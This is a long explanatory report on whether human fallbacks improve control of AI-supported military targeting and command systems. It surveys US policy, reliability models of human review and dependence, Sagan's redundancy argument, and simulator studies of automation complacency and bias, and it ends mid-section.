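# Does a human fallback improve control of AI-supported military and command systems? The evidence and how to test it

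## What a human fallback is and what it would mean for it to improve control

A human fallback is a person who can approve, veto, correct or take over from an automated system when it fails or may have failed. Armed forces have automated parts of warning, targeting and command for decades, usually with an assurance at each new step that such a person remains. The standard US wording is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires any weapon with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no definitions or means of verification.

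The American wording is under revision. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but public sources up to early December do not establish whether a new text exists, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee has sought to write the phrase about appropriate human judgment into law by including it in its draft of the annual defence bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not specify what the required judgment would involve. The draft would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Defense Daily's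 *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiations between the two chambers over the final bill as still under way.

Doctrine has moved towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In them, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Whether the two statements conflict depends on what "in the loop" means.

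### Loops, and four forms of fallback

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the popular terms to the directive's categories. With a human in the loop ("semi-autonomous" in the directive), the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has switched it on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls the match rough, and the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

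The directive does not ban the last category, though it is often misread that way. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" does not require manual control of the weapon. People can exercise it earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Having a person "in the loop" also does not guarantee that anyone can stop a mistake. A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, but that person may be unable to call it back.

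The loop terms, then, locate a person relative to the choice of target and tell us rather little about what the person can do when something goes wrong. For that it helps to separate four forms of fallback:

- Approval before action: an officer must release each strike on a target that software has nominated.
- Veto during action: an air defence crew watches a battery engage incoming missiles on its own and can abort an engagement.
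- Takeover: a drone pilot switches off the automatic flight control and flies the aircraft by hand.
- Manual operation when the machine is down: a headquarters that has lost its network tracks its units with paper maps and voice radio.

If the person does nothing because of fatigue, distraction or a broken link, the engagement goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. Which failure is safer depends on whether the incoming object is an airliner or a missile.

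A second difference is how much of the task the person must be able to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates setups in which a person can only stop the machine from setups in which the person's answers shape the result. Its example is a route planner, which may offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver at every stage. The paper also notes that correcting a machine requires a person roughly as capable as the machine at the task, whereas aborting requires only that the person recognise an error. A veto therefore requires less skill than a takeover, but it only prevents the wrong action and does not supply the right one. Manual operation does not require anyone to spot subtle errors, since a dead screen is hard to miss, but it does require practice and equipment that an organisation has good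 reason to give up once the automation works.

The directive deals mainly with approval and veto. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or ask the operator for more input. It sets no standard for doing the job without the machine. It also covers only weapon systems, which leaves out much of the software that now matters in command. A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action while a person formally decides. Every such system formally has a human fallback who approves its output, but that person may know the situation only through the software. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that merges data from many sensors into one common picture for a commander, which can influence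 the commander's decision even though the system recommends nothing.

### Control as a result

Military usage tends to treat control as a kind of authority. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines it as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" in terms closer to engineering, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having an arrangement in place satisfies both definitions, whether or not it works when needed.

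*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control by results, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals do not conflict with those of the whole. For a single military system, control can be defined more narrowly as the degree to which the system's actions match what those responsible for it intend, including stopping when they want it to stop. On these definitions, the presence of a person is one possible cause of control, and whether it has that effect is an open question.

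This definition of control has three consequences. First, a weapon that never fires is not well controlled if its commander wanted it to fire. The directive's definition of failure likewise expressly rejects minimising risk by never engaging. Second, control is distinct from good conduct, because a system can carry out a criminal or foolish order exactly as given, so "safer" and "better controlled" need separate scores. Third, control is held by a particular party. Chin and colleagues stress that one party may have it while another has lost it. A battery commander may fully intend a strike that the theatre commander would have forbidden.

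An infantry officer's memoir shows why a human's presence is a poor definition of control. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, which went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. A trained person with full authority made the decision, with no machine choosing anything, and the result was still the opposite of what that person intended. Ramos nonetheless argues for keeping people in lethal decisions in close ground combat, while allowing that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. One incident cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that a force can fail to do what its commander wants even when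 a human makes the decision.

Written policy is even further from control, because it may not be followed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, of ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. The ten projects were a small share of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, a fallback that depends on monitoring can hardly work if nobody has arranged the monitoring. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure control over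 AI-enabled decisions.

### The comparison that matters

To show that a human fallback improves control, a test must compare the same system doing the same task at the same tempo with and without a person able to step in. Two other comparisons are easily mistaken for this one. Comparing soldiers with and without software measures the value of the software, and comparing a person with a machine shows which does better alone.

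Tempo means the rate at which events arrive and the time they leave for a response. It has to stay the same because a person who seems to help a lot with ten minutes per target may add nothing with twenty seconds. If the review delays the action, the results should include that delay and count it as a harm when the target escapes or the missile lands.

Even this comparison misses that a fallback may change what people are willing to automate. For example, the directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, including in sudden or saturating attacks. The exemption is reasonable in that the targets are objects and hesitation may kill the defenders. But having a supervisor helps the weapon qualify for a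 lighter review in the setting that leaves the least time to supervise it. Someone assessing the whole policy would have to ask whether the military would have fielded the same system, with the same freedom of action, without an operator as a fallback.

### Five claims that could each turn out false

"A human fallback improves control" bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

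1. *People notice the machine's errors.* The case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of missile attack to be false, is the one that defenders of human oversight like to cite. The relevant number is the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the fallback detects and corrects. It would count against the claim if operators in realistic conditions let most known errors through, or if they queried correct outputs as often as wrong ones, which would mean that their suspicion carried no information.

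2. *They have time and means to act.* Means include a working link, a control that does what its label promises, and enough standing to use it without first asking three other people. Chiodo and colleagues list late notification, too little reaction time and too little power among the ways in which human oversight fails. Evidence against the claim would be cases in which people recognise the fault and the engagement finishes before their order takes effect, or in which a takeover lasts longer than the emergency.

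3. *Their interventions repair more than they break.* People who can correct a machine can also replace a right output with a wrong one, a wrongful override. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 15 of the 20, which sounds excellent, and overturns 30 of the 980 that were right. The result is 35 errors where the machine alone would have made 20. The claim fails if the harm from wrongful overrides exceeds the harm that corrections prevent. Harm is the right unit, because one mistaken strike on a school may outweigh many missed targets.

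4. *They do not fail from the same cause as the machine.* Engineers speak of dependence when a failure in one part of a system makes failure in another more likely, and of common-mode failure when one cause defeats several safeguards together. A decoy may fool a sensor and then fool the officer who looks at the sensor's picture. Ramos's platoon had three sources that agreed, and their agreement was no protection. The claim is in trouble if people do well on the machine's random slips and badly on errors that come from false data, jamming or deception, since an enemy will supply the latter on purpose.

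5. *Formal authority predicts who really controls the outcome.* Formal authority is the entitlement under the rules to make or stop a decision, whatever happens in practice. Most policy works through it, by laying down who must approve what. Suppose that moving the authority to approve from one rank to another leaves the outcomes as they were, while a change in how the software ranks its targets alters them considerably. That would suggest that the software, or whoever configured it, holds more of the control than the person who signs.

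Each claim can fail separately, and how much each one matters depends on the form of fallback. A veto over a fast defensive weapon depends above all on having enough time to use it. Approval in a headquarters may allow plenty of time but fail because of a shared false picture of the situation. An organisation that falls back on manual operation has little need to detect subtle errors, but its people may do the task so badly by hand that switching makes things worse.

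Legal and ethical accounts of oversight address part of this question. Chiodo and colleagues cite a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that effective oversight requires an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's judgment, the power to intervene and intentions that fit the purpose. These are sensible criteria, but a person could meet them all and still rely on the same corrupted data as the machine, so dependence needs a separate claim.

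### Two opposite errors

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing a danger because the machine did not flag it. This lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right, or that is more often right than one's own judgment, which produces wrongful overrides.

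Telling operators to distrust the system may well increase both the number of errors they catch and the number of correct outputs they discard, and whether control improves depends on the balance between the two. The acceptance rate, a popular statistic, is nearly useless alone. If officers accept 95% of a system's recommendations, they may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be right 95% of the time and the officers may be rejecting only the wrong recommendations. An acceptance rate of 60% is just as ambiguous. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator has to know which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting known faults in an exercise. In war, that knowledge often arrives late or never.

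## What reliability models predict about adding a human check

The reviewer who catches 15 errors out of 20 and still leaves the system worse off illustrates a general condition, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Suppose that a machine errs in a share e of the cases that a person reviews. The person catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the outputs that were right. The errors that remain are the machine's mistakes that the person misses, plus the correct outputs that the person spoils:

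total error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The machine alone would have an error rate of e. The fallback therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which requires e·c to be greater than (1 − e)·f.

If the machine errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors (c = 0.6) and spoils 2% of its correct outputs (f = 0.02) lowers total error from 5% to 3.9%. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises total error to 2.38% and causes more than four-fifths of it. The reviewer reduces total error only when the machine's error rate, e, is above f/(c + f), which is about 3.2% here.

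### Why a better machine can make the same reviewer harmful

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but has fewer errors to find in the second. Per 1,000 outputs, the worse machine produces 50 errors to catch and 950 correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly override, while the better machine produces 10 and 990. As e approaches zero, total error approaches f, so improving the machine cannot bring total error below the rate of wrongful overrides. Even if engineers improved the machine until it failed once in 10,000 cases, the system with this reviewer would still fail about once in fifty. To break even at e = 0.01, the reviewer would have to cut wrongful overrides to about 0.6% of correct outputs.

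The same result follows from the odds. This reviewer is 30 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, so an override is fairly good evidence of an error. But the better machine is right 99 times for every time it is wrong, so most overrides will still be mistakes, by about 3.3 to 1 (99/30).

A sensible reviewer would override less often as the machine improved. Accepting every output would leave the error rate at e, so a reviewer who knew the machine's accuracy and their own could always avoid raising it. But nobody knows e for a new system facing an enemy who adapts to it, and a reviewer who becomes less suspicious also catches fewer errors.

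Older evidence from industry suggests that catch rates fall when errors are rare. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It draws on studies in which factory inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects, with the low catch rates occurring at defect rates of 1% or less. It also reports that a checker who expects good work often fails to see an error in plain view. If c fell to 0.3 at e = 0.01 and f stayed at 0.02, total error would be 0.0268. Wrongful overrides might fall too, and the formula cannot show whether they would fall faster than the catch rate.

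The value of e must also come from the outputs the person reviews, which matters a great deal for warning systems. Suppose a system takes 100,000 readings, correctly flags the one that reflects a real attack, and raises a false alarm on 100 others. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, but the officer sees only the 101 alarms, and 99% of those are false. With the same c and f, the officer would dismiss 60 of the 100 false alarms and run a 2% risk of dismissing the real one. Human review of rare alarms can therefore be worthwhile even when the system is very accurate overall.

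### When the two errors do unequal harm

So far each error has counted the same. Let M be the harm from a machine error that gets through and W the harm from a wrongful override. The fallback then reduces expected harm only if e·c·M is greater than (1 − e)·f·W.

Suppose an officer approves strikes, and a strike on the wrong people is ten times as bad as losing a valid target. With the same reviewer, break-even drops to e = 0.0033. At e = 0.01 the review still more than doubles the number of errors, but expected harm per recommendation falls by 40%, because most of the new errors are lost valid targets, which do less harm.

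Now suppose an air defence crew can veto engagements. A machine error wastes an interceptor, while a wrongful veto lets a missile land, which is ten times as bad. The machine would have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time for this crew's vetoes to do more good than harm. If the machine might be firing at an airliner, M becomes very large and the conclusion reverses again.

The ratio of M to W is a moral and political judgment, so no experiment can supply it. Someone has to set it before a trial begins, or each side will afterwards choose the ratio that favours its view.

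The model also needs a separate count for attacks the machine fails to flag. A person who sees only what the machine flags can stop a wrongful strike but cannot catch a missed attack, so c is zero for missed attacks. The model should also include delay. If waiting for approval lets another 1% of valid targets escape, f is effectively 0.03, and break-even in the unweighted example rises from about 3.2% to 4.8%.

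### Checks that fail together

Safety calculations often estimate the machine's failure rate and the person's miss rate separately, then multiply them. For example, if a machine fails 5% of the time and a person doing the check alone would miss 10% of errors, the calculated rate of both failing is 0.5%. This is valid only if the two failures are independent.

Swain and Guttmann give the example of two neighbouring valves, either of which is enough to keep a system working. An operator forgets to reopen a valve once in 100 times. If the two errors were independent, the operator would forget both valves once in 10,000 times. But an operator who forgets one will forget the other, so the true rate is one in 100.

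THERP deals with this by assigning each pair of tasks one of five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas, in which N is the second task's failure rate when it stands alone. The table applies the formulas to a person with N = 0.1, the handbook's estimate for routine checking against a written procedure, and to a machine with e = 0.05.

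| Level of dependence | Chance that the person fails once the machine has failed | With N = 0.1 | Both fail, with e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0073 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0114 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0500 |

Each intermediate formula raises the probability of human failure from N towards 1, by a twentieth, a seventh or half of the distance. High dependence makes joint failure 5.5 times as likely as it would be under independence. With wrongful overrides included at f = 0.02, total error is 0.024 under independence and 0.0465 under high dependence. The machine alone has an error of 0.05, so high dependence removes nearly all the benefit of adding the human check.

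Training does little to reduce joint failures when dependence is high. If a course cut the person's stand-alone miss rate from 10% to 0.1%, joint failures would become a hundred times rarer under independence, but under high dependence they would fall only from 0.0275 to about 0.025, because the person would still fail in half the cases where the machine had failed. Giving the person a separate source of information would help far more.

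These levels are much less well supported than the algebra makes them look. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them because they gave believable answers. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades without a documented technical basis. Their own first estimates, from students running a simulated reactor start-up, range from about 20% to 100% of the way to complete dependence. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes no pair of actions without a joint failure, which probably biases it upwards. Dependence was weaker between actions in different areas of the display. That result is preliminary, but it is relevant to officers who check a system on its own screen. All of this concerns people performing successive tasks or checking each other, so applying it to a machine and its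 supervisor is an extrapolation, and only a count of the cases on which both fail can replace it.

The handbook is more persuasive on how dependence arises. In one worked example, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. Swain and Guttmann judge the chance that the technician will miscalibrate all three without becoming suspicious to be one in a thousand if the mistake calls for large adjustments, and one in ten if it calls for small ones. An enemy who feeds false data to a sensor would likewise have good reason to keep the errors small.

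They also describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while a worker tightened it. In practice, the inspector asked the worker what the figure should be. The worker then tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector, who eventually said it was fine. An analyst who assumed, as is usual, that this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

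The gains from adding checkers shrink quickly. The handbook cites an experiment with electronics inspectors in which the first inspection found 45% of defects, the next two each found about 15% more, and inspections after the sixth found almost nothing new. Swain and Guttmann advise against giving a routine task credit for more than two checkers, which is a reason to doubt that many signatures make a strike approval much more reliable.

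### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

Dependence makes a check less valuable than it seems. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra safeguards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. He was writing about the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and identified three ways this could backfire.

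Adding a component can also add a new way for the whole system to fail. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) recounts Sagan's example of an aircraft, where more engines make it less likely that all of them stop but more likely that one catches fire and causes a crash. Suppose that an engine stops on one flight in 100 and starts a fatal fire on one in 10,000. Going from one engine to two cuts the risk of a crash from about 1% to 0.03%. A third engine leaves the risk at about 0.03%, and a fourth raises it to 0.04%. When guards are added, the equivalent of the engine fire is an insider who helps the attackers. In a command system, it is anyone who can fire weapons or take control. They may do so by mistake or under duress, and their console gives an intruder another way in.

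The next mechanism is shirking, in which people put in less effort because they expect others to do the job. The last is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels protected. The basic formula leaves out overcompensation because it holds e fixed. Suppose a force would trust a machine alone only in easy cases, where it errs 4% of the time. With a reviewer in place, commanders extend its use to harder cases and the error rate doubles to 8%. The reviewer from the first example brings that down to about 5%. In a trial on the harder cases, the reviewer would look like a clear success, even though errors are more frequent than when the machine worked alone on easy ones. The extension may still be worthwhile, depending on what the force gained from it.

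Swain and Guttmann had already rejected one version of the shirking argument, that a worker who knows someone will check the work becomes careless enough to cancel the benefit of the check. They called this a misconception and knew of no such case in the tasks they covered. Their view is plausible when the checker misses only 10% of errors, because the worker's error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit. But when the checker misses 55%, as under high dependence, an increase of about 80% would be enough.

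The predicted effect of shirking depends heavily on whether each added guard is assumed to subtract a fixed amount from everyone's effectiveness or to reduce it by a fixed proportion. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reworks Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Protection peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero at six. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises to about 92% and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100% and stays there. Bunn thought multiplication more realistic, since experienced organisations post many guards, but found no public data on how strong the effect is. Larger forces also allow rules under which no one acts alone, and guards who expect to win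 are less likely to run away.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms, adding guards backfired through infiltration, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make adding guards backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The infiltration result depends on the assumption that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stays constant as their number grows. The simulation therefore shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that it describes real guard forces.

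Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's. Yellman also distinguished failures that one component induces in another from failures that an outside cause produces in both. If a wrong recommendation leads an officer to abandon a correct judgment, the failure is induced, and having the officer decide before seeing the recommendation might prevent it. That would not help if a jammed radar misled both the officer and the software. The officer would then need a source of information that does not depend on the radar.

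### Normal accidents and high reliability

The argument about guards stems from an older one about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely at all. Ding (2024) observes that research on military accidents has centred on this older argument since Sagan applied its two opposing theories to nuclear command.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity (small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw) and tight coupling (the effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening). Safeguards add parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to combine. Operators of such systems also face contradictory demands. They must follow a drill immediately because the system is tightly coupled, yet be able to depart from it on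 the spot because the system is complex. A human fallback in a fast air defence system would have to do both within seconds.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to overlapping responsibilities, constant practice, open reporting of mistakes, and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. On this view, redundancy is effective if an organisation keeps working at it. In the model, practice can raise c and keep f low, whereas Perrow's theory implies that the most important dependence is the kind nobody thought to look for.

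It is hard to decide between the two theories from the accident record. The Hudson Institute cites Sagan's name for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". A false nuclear alarm that ends without a launch can be taken as proof that the safeguards work, or as proof that the system keeps producing situations in which they might fail. But the theories make different predictions about training. If the high-reliability researchers are right, training should preserve the benefit of a human check as tempo and complexity increase, whereas if Perrow is right, the benefit should shrink however good the training is.

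The successful cases may also not generalize far. A carrier crew lands aircraft every flying day and finds out at once when something has gone wrong, while the crew of a missile warning centre may serve for years without seeing a real attack. Ding argues that officials and contractors set end users up to fail by how they choose to develop military software. If so, c and f partly reflect decisions made long before the operator began using the system.

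### The numbers that measurement has to supply

The models show which quantities determine whether a human check improves control, but not their values. Researchers need experiments to measure e, c and f for the actual task, the degree of dependence between person and machine, and the extra risk that commanders accept once a fallback is in place.

The catch rate is the hardest of these to estimate when the machine is good. If the machine errs 1% of the time, a trial with 1,000 recommendations contains about ten errors. If reviewers catch six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With f = 0.02, the break-even error rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points would take more than 90 errors, or over 9,000 recommendations.

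Planting known faults gives testers more errors to study, but it can change how the checkers behave. Inspectors find a larger share of defects when defects are common, so the catch rate in an exercise where one output in ten is wrong is probably higher than it would be for a machine that errs once in a hundred. Bunn wanted security exercises to measure the effects Sagan described, but warned that people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

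## Laboratory and simulator studies of people supervising automation

Psychologists have planted faults in simulated cockpits and control rooms for decades, and their experiments are the main source of data on how often people catch such faults. Many of these experiments test ideas from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper that reported no experiment. It discussed process plants and flight decks where a computer ran normal operation and a person stood ready to take over. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and hard, and automation removes the daily practice that would prepare operators for them.

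Manual control depends on timing, and an experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill and may overshoot too. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so at that moment they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

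The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act within seconds has to decide on minimal information.

Bainbridge also thought that watching was difficult. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is inadequate, it is unclear on what basis a human should reject them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which is too strong, because a person may have information that the computer lacks, or may recognise an absurd answer without being able to produce the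 right one.

The remedies Bainbridge proposed depend on how quickly a fault must be handled. If there are several minutes, a person can work out what is happening, but if there are only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Between these extremes, heavily rehearsed drills can give operators more time. Operators might also run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The automatic systems that fail least may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge also warned that making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert would make them stop trusting it, a risk that also applies to planting errors in a working command system.

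*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though their own solutions (training, procedures, design and automation) would rarely work without it. This criticism applies to the experiments that follow. They score responses to faults that the experimenter planned, so they measure little of people's ability to cope with unplanned problems.

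### Complacency

The best-known test of Bainbridge's worry about monitoring is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design. At a simulated flight console, 24 adults aged 19 to 43 each kept a target centred with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks, and supervised four gauges whose readings sometimes drifted out of range. An automatic routine detected and corrected most of the gauge faults, and the participant had ten seconds to catch any it missed.

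Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people with the alternating routine caught more of its failures, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Detection stayed low among people whose routine never varied, surprisingly regardless of whether its constant rate was high or low. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-rate group improved but did not catch up.

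Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. The instructions did tell participants to focus on the manual tasks because the gauges were automated, and it can be sensible to look away from something a machine usually handles. But the group that neglected the gauges did no better at tracking or fuel management, so it gained nothing measurable from doing so.

In a further experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People therefore seem to miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention, rather than because they are unable to watch. An officer who only supervises one system may do it well, at least for the half hour these sessions lasted, but one who also answers the radio and briefs a superior is much closer to the group that missed the faults.

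The automated routine in this study missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, far more than any military would tolerate in a warning system. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be harmful with automation that was 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

### Omission and commission errors

Participants in the complacency experiment could err only by failing to notice something, but a machine that gives instructions can also lead a person to do the wrong thing. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The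 students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions despite other evidence (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

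The aided group still did better overall. The table separates the events by whether the aid was right. The figures for the 12 aid errors are the totals minus the ordinary events. The last row is a calculation, because Skitka did not test the aid without a person.

| Who responded | Correct out of 88 when the aid was right | Correct out of 12 when the aid was wrong or silent | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
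| Person without the aid | 71.9 | 11.8 | 83.7 |
| Person with the aid | 83.0 | 5.6 | 88.7 |
| Aid acting alone (calculated) | 88 | 0 | 88 |

People with an aid caught five more events per hundred than people without one. The more relevant comparison here is between the aid with a human fallback and the aid alone, and there the gain was less than one event per hundred. Even that slightly overstates the benefit, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a catch, including a wrong one.

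The results fit the reliability model well. The aid erred on 12% of events, and the students caught 47% of its errors but failed to carry out 5.6% of its correct instructions. At these rates, a human check reduces total errors only if the aid errs more than about 10.7% of the time. If the aid had been right 95% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, their involvement would have raised the error rate from 5% to about 8%.

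A gauge event lapsed after ten seconds, so most of the spoiled instructions were probably answered too late or missed rather than deliberately refused. A veto rule would avoid this problem, but the person would then have to stop each wrong action in time.

In another experiment, Skitka tested remedies for these errors on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The second crew member had to help monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as individuals. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did training people that they must verify. Only teaching people about the two kinds of error helped, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but omission errors did not change. Having two officers approve a target may therefore add little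 if both watch the same screen and have other work.

Later experiments distinguish three ways people make commission errors. Some people do not look up the information that would expose the mistake. Others look it up but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. A display that puts the raw data beside the recommendation addresses only the first problem. Software logs may record that an officer opened the surveillance image before approving a strike, but not whether the officer compared it with the recommendation.

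### Recovering after the automation fails

After detecting a failure, a person must take over the task, and researchers call the difficulty of doing so the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris published a much-cited experiment on it in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system (a program that recommends or makes decisions from coded rules) until it failed and they had to decide for themselves. After the failure, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next.

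That loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people kept, and it was smaller under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed it to people passively receiving a solution instead of actively working out the situation. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because people do not lose a skill within one session. Training in manual skills may therefore not be enough if the system gives people no reason to think about the current situation.

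*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides the work more finely, into monitoring the display, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which a human, a computer or both could do each step. Automating the last step helped most while everything worked, but it also damaged recovery after a failure. Performance was worse when human and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. A military-style simulator study, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), likewise found that people responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release themselves than under full automation.

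These problems do not always appear. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, let a computer do it for ten, and then take over again. They repeated this four times, and people showed no significant loss when they returned to manual control. Ten minutes may be too short for people to disengage from the task, and these participants went back to manual work regularly. The result supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should spend part of each shift in control.

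### The meta-analysis and its critics

Single experiments of this kind are small, so in 2014 Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined the results of 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated the work as a sequence of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or took over a later one.

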